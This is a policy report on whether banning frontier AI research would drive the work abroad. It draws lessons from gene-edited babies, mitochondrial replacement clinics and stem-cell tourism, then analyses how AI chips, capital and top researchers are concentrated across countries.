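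The small number of projects would still make leakage hard to detect. Suppose each of the 11 projects without an exemption would have produced one paper a year, or 33 over three years. If leakage was 20%, all the foreign laboratories combined would publish only six or seven extra papers. One productive team could account for that many. Laboratories also may not publish their most sensitive results.

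The suspensions since 2025 should be easier to study. They affect about twice as many projects, and researchers could follow the teams through the addresses on their papers, as the 2021 analysis did for stem-cell scientists. The suspended tuberculosis teams would be especially informative because other tuberculosis researchers kept their funding and could serve as a comparison group.

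## Where does banned biomedicine go?

Some rules in reproductive medicine ban the work itself, unlike the American limits on funding for stem-cell and virus research. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. The United States has had an effective ban since December 2015, when Congress added a rider to its annual spending law. The rider prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves such an embryo. A trial without the FDA's permission is illegal even if private investors pay for it.

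### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. His team had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in the experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. A third child was born in 2019.

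According to the official findings quoted in *Making sense of it all*, He Jiankui began assembling a secret team, which included foreigners, in June 2016, and later recruited eight couples using forged ethics papers. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in their place. The doctors who transferred the embryos apparently did not know about the editing, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a legal comparison of how countries apply old rules to new reproductive techniques.

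Chinese health ministry guidelines had banned altering the genes of embryos for reproduction since 2003, well before He Jiankui did it. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* lists four sets of Chinese rules that he violated, but describes them as departmental documents with little legal force and few penalties. The health authorities could revoke a clinic's licence, but that was little threat to him, since he was not a doctor and had deceived the clinics.

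Several American scientists knew something about the project. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he was in China when couples gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done human research on the project. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email months before the births and replied that he disapproved.

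Despite these American connections, the project mainly exploited weak enforcement in the country where its leader already worked. He Jiankui had returned from the United States to Shenzhen in 2012, three years before Congress passed the rider, so the dates don't support the idea that the research moved to China to escape it. He recruited Chinese couples for work that China also banned, and he had to hide it from the authorities, which he wouldn't have needed to do in a haven. If a foreign colleague did work there that American rules prevented at home, that part would count as relocation, but it would involve very few people.

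### How China and Russia responded

Chinese authorities suspended the research within days, and the university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, apparently because no other crime in Chinese law fitted the case. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* notes that similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France.

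China then made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases, under an amendment in force since 1 March 2021. A new civil code also requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethics, and in 2024 the science ministry issued ethics guidelines that rule out clinical research on heritable gene editing. Even so, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* finds that many older rules in the field remain administrative, and that penalties are often only a warning or public criticism.

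The scandal also affected Russia. In June 2019 the scientist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos for women with HIV, and soon switched to preventing inherited deafness. Russian law did not mention heritable editing. In October, before anyone in Russia had started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, the health ministry decided under international pressure that its list of approved fertility treatments did not allow the procedure. Rebrikov said he would not proceed without approval and continued with laboratory work.

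### Mitochondrial replacement abroad

An earlier controversy had led to China's 2003 guidelines. That year a team including John Zhang reported a pregnancy in China after moving genetic material between fertilised eggs to treat infertility. None of the three fetuses survived, and the health ministry quickly banned the technique for treating infertility. Zhang later ran a fertility clinic in New York and used a related method, mitochondrial replacement, with a patient who travelled to Mexico.

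Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, carry a small amount of DNA. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In the version Zhang used, an embryologist replaces the chromosomes in a donor's egg with the mother's, then fertilises the egg with the father's sperm. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and healthy mitochondria from the donor.

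Zhang's New Hope Fertility Center treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. The team rebuilt and fertilised five eggs at its laboratory in Manhattan. Four developed into embryos ready for testing, but only one had the normal number of chromosomes. The clinic froze that embryo and shipped it to its branch in Guadalajara, Mexico, where doctors transferred it to the mother. She returned to New York and gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

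A member of the team said they had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules". Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) examined that claim in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*. Mexico had no law specifically on assisted reproduction, but its research rules allowed assisted reproduction experiments only to treat infertility, and this one was meant to prevent disease. When Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano learned that the team had altered the eggs in New York, they concluded that the Mexican rules could not apply to that step. Mexico might have punished the team if they had done it there.

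The FDA objected to the part done in New York. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) treated the altered embryo as a drug and found that he had exported it without a valid exemption. In April 2016 he had promised not to use the technique in the United States again to support procedures abroad until the FDA authorised a trial, but his companies were still advertising the technique. According to Gizmodo, he had said the treatment could cost up to $100,000. The FDA imposed no specific penalty in the letter and had taken no further action by 2021.

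The trip to Mexico appears to predate the American ban that people usually blame for it. The birth in early April 2016 implies that doctors transferred the embryo around the summer of 2015, months before Congress passed the rider. At that point the clinic would have had to go through the FDA's ordinary approval process. The meeting request described in the FDA's letter came on 22 April 2016, about two weeks after the birth. If one step of a project is easy to move, the prospect of slow or uncertain approval may be reason enough to move it.

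Zhang's team later formed a joint business with the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv, which had reported a birth in January 2017 using a similar technique. It charged Ukrainian patients about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. At least nine children had been born through the clinic's programme by 2021, but *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* mentions only one pregnancy in a foreign patient, a woman from Sweden. The Ukrainian doctors had begun without Zhang, so most of these births are poor evidence that American rules moved work abroad.

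A trial in Athens is a clearer case of research crossing a border. The Spanish firm Embryotools worked with a Greek clinic to test mitochondrial replacement as an infertility treatment. In Spain the project would have needed a favourable report from a national commission and then approval from regional or local health authorities. Greece's regulator could approve it under existing rules, and did so in 2016. The trial had 25 participants and produced at least five births. The team said it would seek Spanish approval if the trial succeeded, so the move was not meant to be permanent. A regulator still supervised the work, whereas Marwala fears that research will move to places with few safety checks.

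### Stem-cell clinics and Próspera

Clinics in Mexico, Panama and many other countries sell stem-cell injections for conditions such as arthritis and autism, without good evidence that they work. Patients usually travel to the clinic. An injection needs little equipment, and the patient can fly home within days.

Hundreds of clinics have sold such treatments in the United States too, so many American patients didn't need to go abroad. The FDA generally regulates cells as a drug that needs approval if a clinic has more than minimally altered them, the same test it applied to Zhang's embryo. Many American clinics have argued that their products fall outside the drug rules, which is avoidance by legal form rather than leakage.

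Próspera, a business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, was set up to attract companies by offering lighter rules. The American start-up Minicircle has offered an unapproved gene therapy there, intended to increase muscle, at a reported price of about $25,000. Customers fly in for an injection. Like the stem-cell clinics, Minicircle moved a treatment and its buyers without moving a large laboratory.

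Honduras has tried to close the zone. Its Congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. The dispute was mainly about national sovereignty and had little to do with medicine. Próspera's developer responded to the repeal by claiming almost $11 billion in compensation, so closing a haven can also be expensive for its host.

### The embryo-editing start-ups

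Several American companies formed in the mid-2020s hoped to edit human embryos and eventually use them to start pregnancies. One of them, Bootstrap Bio of California, considered holding human trials in Honduras. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, cites a June 2025 Bloomberg report that the company might begin trials there in 2026 or 2027. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the company's co-founder suggested on a podcast that it was considering gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025.

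Manhattan Genomics, in New York, stopped work at about the same time after its founders fell out. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, one founder attributed the split to a Cayman Islands entity that the other, Cathy Tie, had set up. Tie described this as a matter of corporate governance, and a company registered in the Caymans need not do any research there. Her next company, Origin Genomics, has promised to operate only in the United States, where it hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if the law changes.

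*The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised $30 million from backers including Coinbase's head, Brian Armstrong, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Katherine Long of The Wall Street Journal said Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Her team could not establish whether the research itself would move or how American customers would be involved. Executives had said privately that they had found an interested couple. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, disputes this and says Preventive will not bring a baby to term until research shows the technique is safe.

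Preventive has little reason to move its laboratory yet. The rider prevents trials that would start a pregnancy, but private funders can still pay for laboratory studies of embryos in the United States. Zimmer (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, will support the next stage of embryo-editing research at Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University in New York.

A company willing to take the risk could move the final step abroad quickly. Max Berry, co-founder of another biotech company, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that someone with good funding could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies estimated that it would take well over a decade just to understand the risks. A company in a permissive jurisdiction would still face the problem that CRISPR may edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, while doctors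 can safely test only a few cells before a transfer.

Licence terms may also still bind companies that move abroad. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the more precise gene-editing methods, told Undark that its licences prohibit making heritable changes to human embryos. A company that broke its licence would risk a lawsuit and lose lawful access to the technology.

### When havens close

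A scandal can harm a country enough that its government stops allowing research banned elsewhere. China acted after Zhang's failed pregnancy in 2003 and again after the 2018 embryo-editing scandal, and Russia acted after seeing the reaction to the 2018 case. Foreign criticism influenced the later decisions because both governments wanted to protect their reputations and had little income to lose from embryo editing.

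Publicity and criticism alone were less effective. Greek regulators let their trial continue after the country's bioethics commission recommended against such trials in 2017. Ukraine made no clear effort to stop its clinic. Neither country faced a known injury to a child or a scandal like China's. The Mexican case drew worldwide attention, but most of it focused on a healthy baby and a New York doctor, so Mexico had little to gain from acting. But Honduras turned against its zones without a medical scandal.

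A formal ban in a haven country may also have little effect. China's 2003 ban did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies in 2018, and *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* reports that some prohibited fertility services were still available in Chinese clinics years later.

A country that hosted restricted AI research might tolerate a much worse scandal than one that hosted banned biomedicine. Greece had little to lose if its trial of 25 people ended, but a Gulf state with billions of dollars invested in data centres could lose far more by closing them. An AI accident could also harm people in many countries and be hard to trace to the laboratory that caused it.

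### Small steps and large programmes

The work that crossed borders in these cases was small and cheap. A clinic can ship a frozen embryo, and a patient can fly out for an injection. But cheap work doesn't always move. He Jiankui stayed in Shenzhen, and many stem-cell clinics stayed in the United States, because weak enforcement let them operate where they were. Harrington has estimated that embryo editing could eventually cost $2,000 to $5,000 per treatment cycle, but getting there would take years of expensive research, most of which his company can do legally at home.

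Embryo research is unusually easy to split between countries because the forbidden step is one of the cheapest. Transferring an embryo takes a single clinic visit after all the laboratory work. In frontier AI, a ban on large training runs would restrict the most expensive step, which a company could not carry out in a small borrowed facility. Running a finished model abroad, or using it to conduct small experiments there, would be much more like shipping a frozen embryo to a foreign clinic.

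## How concentrated are the chips and money behind frontier AI?

To do a forbidden training run abroad, a company would need a foreign site with enough compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres and power that support them. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, but a chip's location does not determine who owns or uses it. For example, one company can own a data centre in Tennessee while another uses it to train a model for customers in Europe. Location affects how much equipment a haven already has, but ownership also matters because it affects who would have to agree to a move.

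### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's known AI chip clusters, and China had 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

A newer estimate is based on chip shipments instead of buildings. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records are a good indication of where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI last updated the underlying database on 12 November 2026.

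The American share of AI compute is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site yam News, reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are less powerful, so its share of compute is much smaller.

Smuggling could make China's true share higher. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. By then, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the customs data missed every smuggled chip, the median estimate would add about 3 percentage points to China's share, and the highest about 8.

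According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries, which American export controls generally allow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so the machines' locations don't reliably show who is using them.

### Who owns them and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Almost the same share is located in the United States, but this is a coincidence, since the five companies have data centres in other countries and other companies own chips in America.

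OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute, and in 2026 it agreed to rent much of that compute to Anthropic. Google's and Meta's labs presumably mostly use their parent companies' chips.

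An AI lab that rents its chips can move abroad without abandoning billions of dollars of its own equipment, unlike a steelmaker, but it can't take the chips with it. If Anthropic moved, the machines it rents in Tennessee would stay with SpaceX, which could rent them to someone else. Anthropic would have to find spare capacity abroad, and some of the largest potential suppliers would be the same American cloud companies.

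The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10% to 15%, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest was probably used to recommend posts and adverts, run freely available models, or serve smaller developers.

### From chip design to data centre

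Moving a laboratory would not give it a new source of chips. Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries, and some steps depend almost entirely on one supplier.

A designer such as Nvidia or AMD first works out the chip's physical layout, which takes a year or longer for the most advanced chips, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts American companies' share of the market for chip designs and design software at 85%.

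The designer sends its files to a fabrication plant, which builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies them.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit, and server makers build these units into racks for data centres.

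A laboratory that moved from California to Singapore would still buy or rent chips that TSMC makes with ASML's machines, probably to an American design. It would compete for those chips with the laboratories that stayed in California, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the supply chain as increasingly strained.

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It expects Nvidia in 2028 to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 99 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

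The shortage would make it hard for an American company to rebuild in China with local chips, and it limits how quickly Chinese laboratories could expand if American ones stopped.

### Who pays

Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned capital spending of $650 billion that year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and other American companies, so it is reasonable to estimate that companies under US jurisdiction account for roughly two-thirds of the total.

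China's largest investors spend much less. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Aesop Academy (2026). It planned to pay for most of this from its own profits. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

Alphabet and Meta can fund their laboratories from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on revenue and outside investors. Some of those investors are also suppliers to the laboratories, including Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which own parts of Anthropic. Foreign investors also hold stakes, such as Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI.

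OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing this fast might be able to pay for a move itself if it kept its customers. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in compute.

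By mid-2026, capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, so they increasingly need lenders and outside investors. A foreign government could help fund a haven for restricted research, as Gulf states have begun to do, but it would still have to obtain the chips.

### What would it take to rebuild Colossus 2 abroad?

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. By November, a site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 still had more compute because its chips perform more computation per megawatt.

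A copy of the Colossus 2 data center would need about 440,000 advanced Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes two clusters of about 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. If countries other than the United States and China held 18% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, they had the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s between them, and the copy would need almost a third of that.

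Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion to build and equip. The table compares it with three other sites, using data from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column shows each site's cost divided by its compute.

| Site and main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (Nvidia) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | $32,000 |
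| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Nvidia) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | $31,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | $48,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | $79,000 |

All four costs are about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably applies a similar rate to every site. The other sites' costs are therefore not independent evidence for the price of Colossus 2, and the figures may miss local differences in building costs. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If cost rises in proportion to power, Colossus 2 would cost about $26 billion to $50 billion, with the same 80% confidence.

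A company using Huawei's chips would need almost 14 sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2. By the same estimates, those sites would cost about $88 billion and use more than 2,300 MW of power.

Construction could be quick. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in late February 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and the site reached 946 MW in mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. But the company was extending an existing site, and it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites generally take under two years. At Horinger, individual buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation. A company building in an unfamiliar country would probably need closer to two years than 16 months, and longer if it had to wait for power.

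Any copy would also fall behind during construction. Compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a copy of Colossus 2 that took 16 months to build would open with about a fifth of the compute of the largest site at the time, and one that took two years would open with about a tenth. But a ban might slow this growth if companies were building the largest sites for the work it prohibited.

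A company could save time by renting existing foreign capacity, or by persuading a chip owner to ship chips to an empty building that already had power. The second option would depend on whether the US government allowed the export.

A laboratory that restarted with fewer chips would lose proportionally less research speed than computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

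If the same relationship held for a laboratory that moved and kept 29% of its compute, the laboratory would work at about 53% of its former speed. In the leakage formula, q, the relative productivity of relocated work, would therefore be about 0.53. This is a rough estimate for a whole research programme. A single very large training run would slow down more, taking about 3.5 times as long with 29% of the chips.

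### Spare capacity and better algorithms

A laboratory could continue its work without most of the world's compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's total compute was equal to less than half of the estimated 3.6 million H100-equivalents located outside the United States and China. OpenAI could in principle outbid some of the companies using those chips for adverts or older models.

In practice those chips are spread across many sites, and other customers have contracts for them. Supply is also tight, and the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026 by May. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, which would leave much less for a relocating laboratory to bid for.

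Foreign capacity is growing quickly, even though its share is shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the share going outside the United States fell from 28% to 22% in one year, other countries would still receive nearly twice as much new compute as the year before.

Some planned foreign sites are as large as those in America. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters included plans for up to 3,000 MW in South Korea and 1,000 MW each in France and India, all due by 2028. Such plans often change, though, and the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking by planned capacity are all American. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) puts North America's share of the power proposed in 2025 at 80%.

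Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a lasting ban, because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that language-model algorithms double in efficiency about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needs all of Colossus 2 today would need an eighth of that compute in two years, or about 139,000 H100-equivalents. Meta's data centre in Los Lunas, New Mexico, has nearly that much and cost an estimated $4.5 billion. The doubling time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, however, which would put the requirement after two years between 40,000 and 340,000 H100-equivalents.

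A country that banned a particular capability could therefore rely on the scarcity of large computing sites for only a few years. As algorithms improve, a foreign laboratory with far fewer chips could eventually reach the level that an American one had given up. This would take longer if the ban also slowed research on making algorithms more efficient.

Chinese laboratories have come close to the frontier with much less compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, according to Parrack, yet Brookings estimates that China's best models trail by several months or more. Chinese progress may depend partly on American work. Parrack warns that China could erase much of the American lead by training on the outputs of American models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods. Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American ones stopped advancing.

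## Would AI researchers move?

A company that found enough chips abroad would still need people who know how to use them. Estimates of where to find those people depend heavily on who counts as a top researcher.

### Where top researchers train and work

The longest-running count covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, closed in 2025, and Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continues its work with a sample of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Both use the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. The table also includes 2019 figures, based on a sample of only 675, from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United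 States?* (2025).

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

The American share fell, but the number of American-based authors grew. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, so if the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number based in the United States rose by about 60%.

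China's gain came in roughly equal parts from training more researchers and from keeping more of them. The share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China rose from 57% to 69%. If that share had stayed at 57%, Chinese-trained authors working in China would have made up about 32% of all authors in 2025 instead of 39%.

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect guide to the people a ban would affect. Many are students or professors. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep much of their most valuable work secret, so counting conference authors misses some of the staff who matter most.

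Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a much broader definition. Its data, from the company Zeki, cover people outside China who have produced research papers, datasets, new models or other visible AI work. By this count, the United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India, which came second with 50,460. Germany had 48,520 and Britain 34,370, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had about 6,500 between them.

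American laboratories depend heavily on people from other countries. In 2019 only 31% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China. By 2025 the share with first degrees from China was roughly 35%, according to The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*. There is less evidence on frontier companies, but when Meta named 11 researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, The New York Times reported that all 11 were immigrants and seven came from China.

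### Fewer newcomers, few departures

Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year, since they match the difference between how many people in the sample work in each country and how many took their first degree there. For every American-trained researcher in China there were 30 Chinese-trained ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

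Recent migration looks much weaker. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including a drop of 80% in the last year. Its figures for net flow (arrivals minus departures) appear to be monthly averages. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022, the peak year, and 312 in 2025, when Britain gained 62, Saudi Arabia 37 and the United Arab Emirates 31, while Germany lost 29. The Gulf's gains are tiny compared with the American workforce, and no European country in the data had a mass influx. Across all fields, BCG (2026) finds that international moves by people with PhDs fell by 19%, with English-speaking countries losing ground to continental Europe.

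China has tried to attract foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, but *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that few have come. China has done better at keeping its own graduates. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Rival expansion in China could therefore happen even if no researchers left California.

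Most Chinese researchers who were already at American institutions stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-trained authors in the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Many Chinese scientists had reasons to leave during those years, including visa delays, suspicion of espionage and pandemic travel bans, but none of these pressures made their research illegal.

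### How elite scientists respond to taxes

The best causal evidence comes from taxes, because governments change them often and economists can follow inventors through the addresses on their patents. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied moves between American states by star scientists, defined as those in the top 5% by number of recent patents. For each pair of states, they compared changes in the flow of scientists with changes in the tax gap, so permanent differences between the states, such as climate, could not produce the result. Migration changed only after taxes did, which makes it less likely that some other trend caused both.

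They estimated a long-run elasticity of 1.8 for personal income tax. This means that if scientists' after-tax income in one state rises by 1% relative to another, the number moving to the first state from the second grows by about 1.8%. If 100 star scientists a year were moving from California to Texas, and a tax change raised after-tax income in Texas by 5% relative to California, the number would rise to about 109 a year. If California had 5,000 star scientists, the nine extra departures would be less than 0.2% of them each year, although the losses would add up if the tax gap lasted.

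Moving abroad is harder. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva followed inventors in eight rich countries from 1977. Because a country may raise taxes just as its economy worsens, they compared superstars (the top 1% by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them) with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups faced similar economic conditions, but superstars were more likely to earn enough to pay the top tax rate.

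The number of superstars working in their home country hardly responded to the net-of-tax rate, which is the share of each extra dollar that a person keeps after tax. The elasticity was about 0.03, compared with about 1 for foreign superstars.

The difference between foreign and native researchers matters a great deal for American AI, because 69% of NeurIPS authors in the United States in 2019 were foreign-trained. Suppose a country has 1,000 superstar researchers, of whom 690 are foreign. If its top tax rate rises from 40% to 46%, researchers keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a fall of 10%. The country would end up with about 69 fewer foreign researchers and one fewer native, a loss of 7%. If all 1,000 were natives, it would lose three.

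The example probably overstates the response in American AI, because many people with foreign first degrees have since become citizens or settled permanently. Part of the loss would also be foreigners who never came, whom a count of departures would miss.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes than other inventors did, but less strongly to taxes in a country where their employer did more of its research. A large company can transfer someone to another office, but the transfer is less attractive if most of the company's research stays behind.

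### Why a ban is different from a tax

A researcher whose project becomes illegal can switch to a lawful one, perhaps with the same employer and salary, and so has less need to move abroad. An engineer who trains large models, for example, could work on medical AI or on making existing models cheaper to run. Switching projects would not help a researcher avoid an income tax, because the tax applies whatever the project.

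For someone who cares mainly about the forbidden work, however, a ban is a much stronger reason to move than any realistic tax. The elasticities cannot measure how much stronger because, like the factory studies, they reflect responses to small changes in cost.

A ban would also affect a whole team at once. A tax changes each person's reasons for leaving separately, and the first to go must leave their colleagues behind. If a law shut down a 50-person project, an employer or a foreign government could offer to move the whole team, so people who moved could keep working with many of their colleagues. But researchers who believed the work was dangerous might welcome the law, and those who disagreed with the law might wait for Congress to repeal it.

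### What keeps researchers in place

Colleagues are hard to replace because research on large models requires many specialities. One engineer may know how to keep a training run going when hundreds of chips fail, while another designs the data and a third measures the result. Much of what they know isn't written down. AI World mapped the institutions behind all the 2025 NeurIPS papers and found that the work is increasingly concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. A researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving house. Stem-cell scientists ranked a strong network of collaborators above state funding when they considered a move.

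Access to compute also gives researchers a reason to stay with their employers. Even a top scientist with a few hundred chips cannot test ideas that need tens of thousands, so a higher salary at a small foreign laboratory may not make up for the lost compute.

Paying researchers in shares discourages them from moving abroad on their own, but it hardly discourages a whole firm from relocating. At technology companies, an employee's shares usually vest (become theirs to keep) over about four years. Someone with $8 million in shares who resigns after one year may forfeit $6 million, which a foreign recruiter would have to make up. If the company itself opened a foreign laboratory and transferred the employee, the shares would normally keep vesting.

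Moving can disrupt a partner's career or a child's schooling, and a recruiter may be unable to make up for that. Visas can also discourage researchers from moving, because a foreign researcher who has waited years for American permanent residence may lose the chance to get it by leaving too soon. Naturalised citizens can leave and return freely, and a researcher with a second passport already has somewhere else to live and work.

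### What makes moving easier

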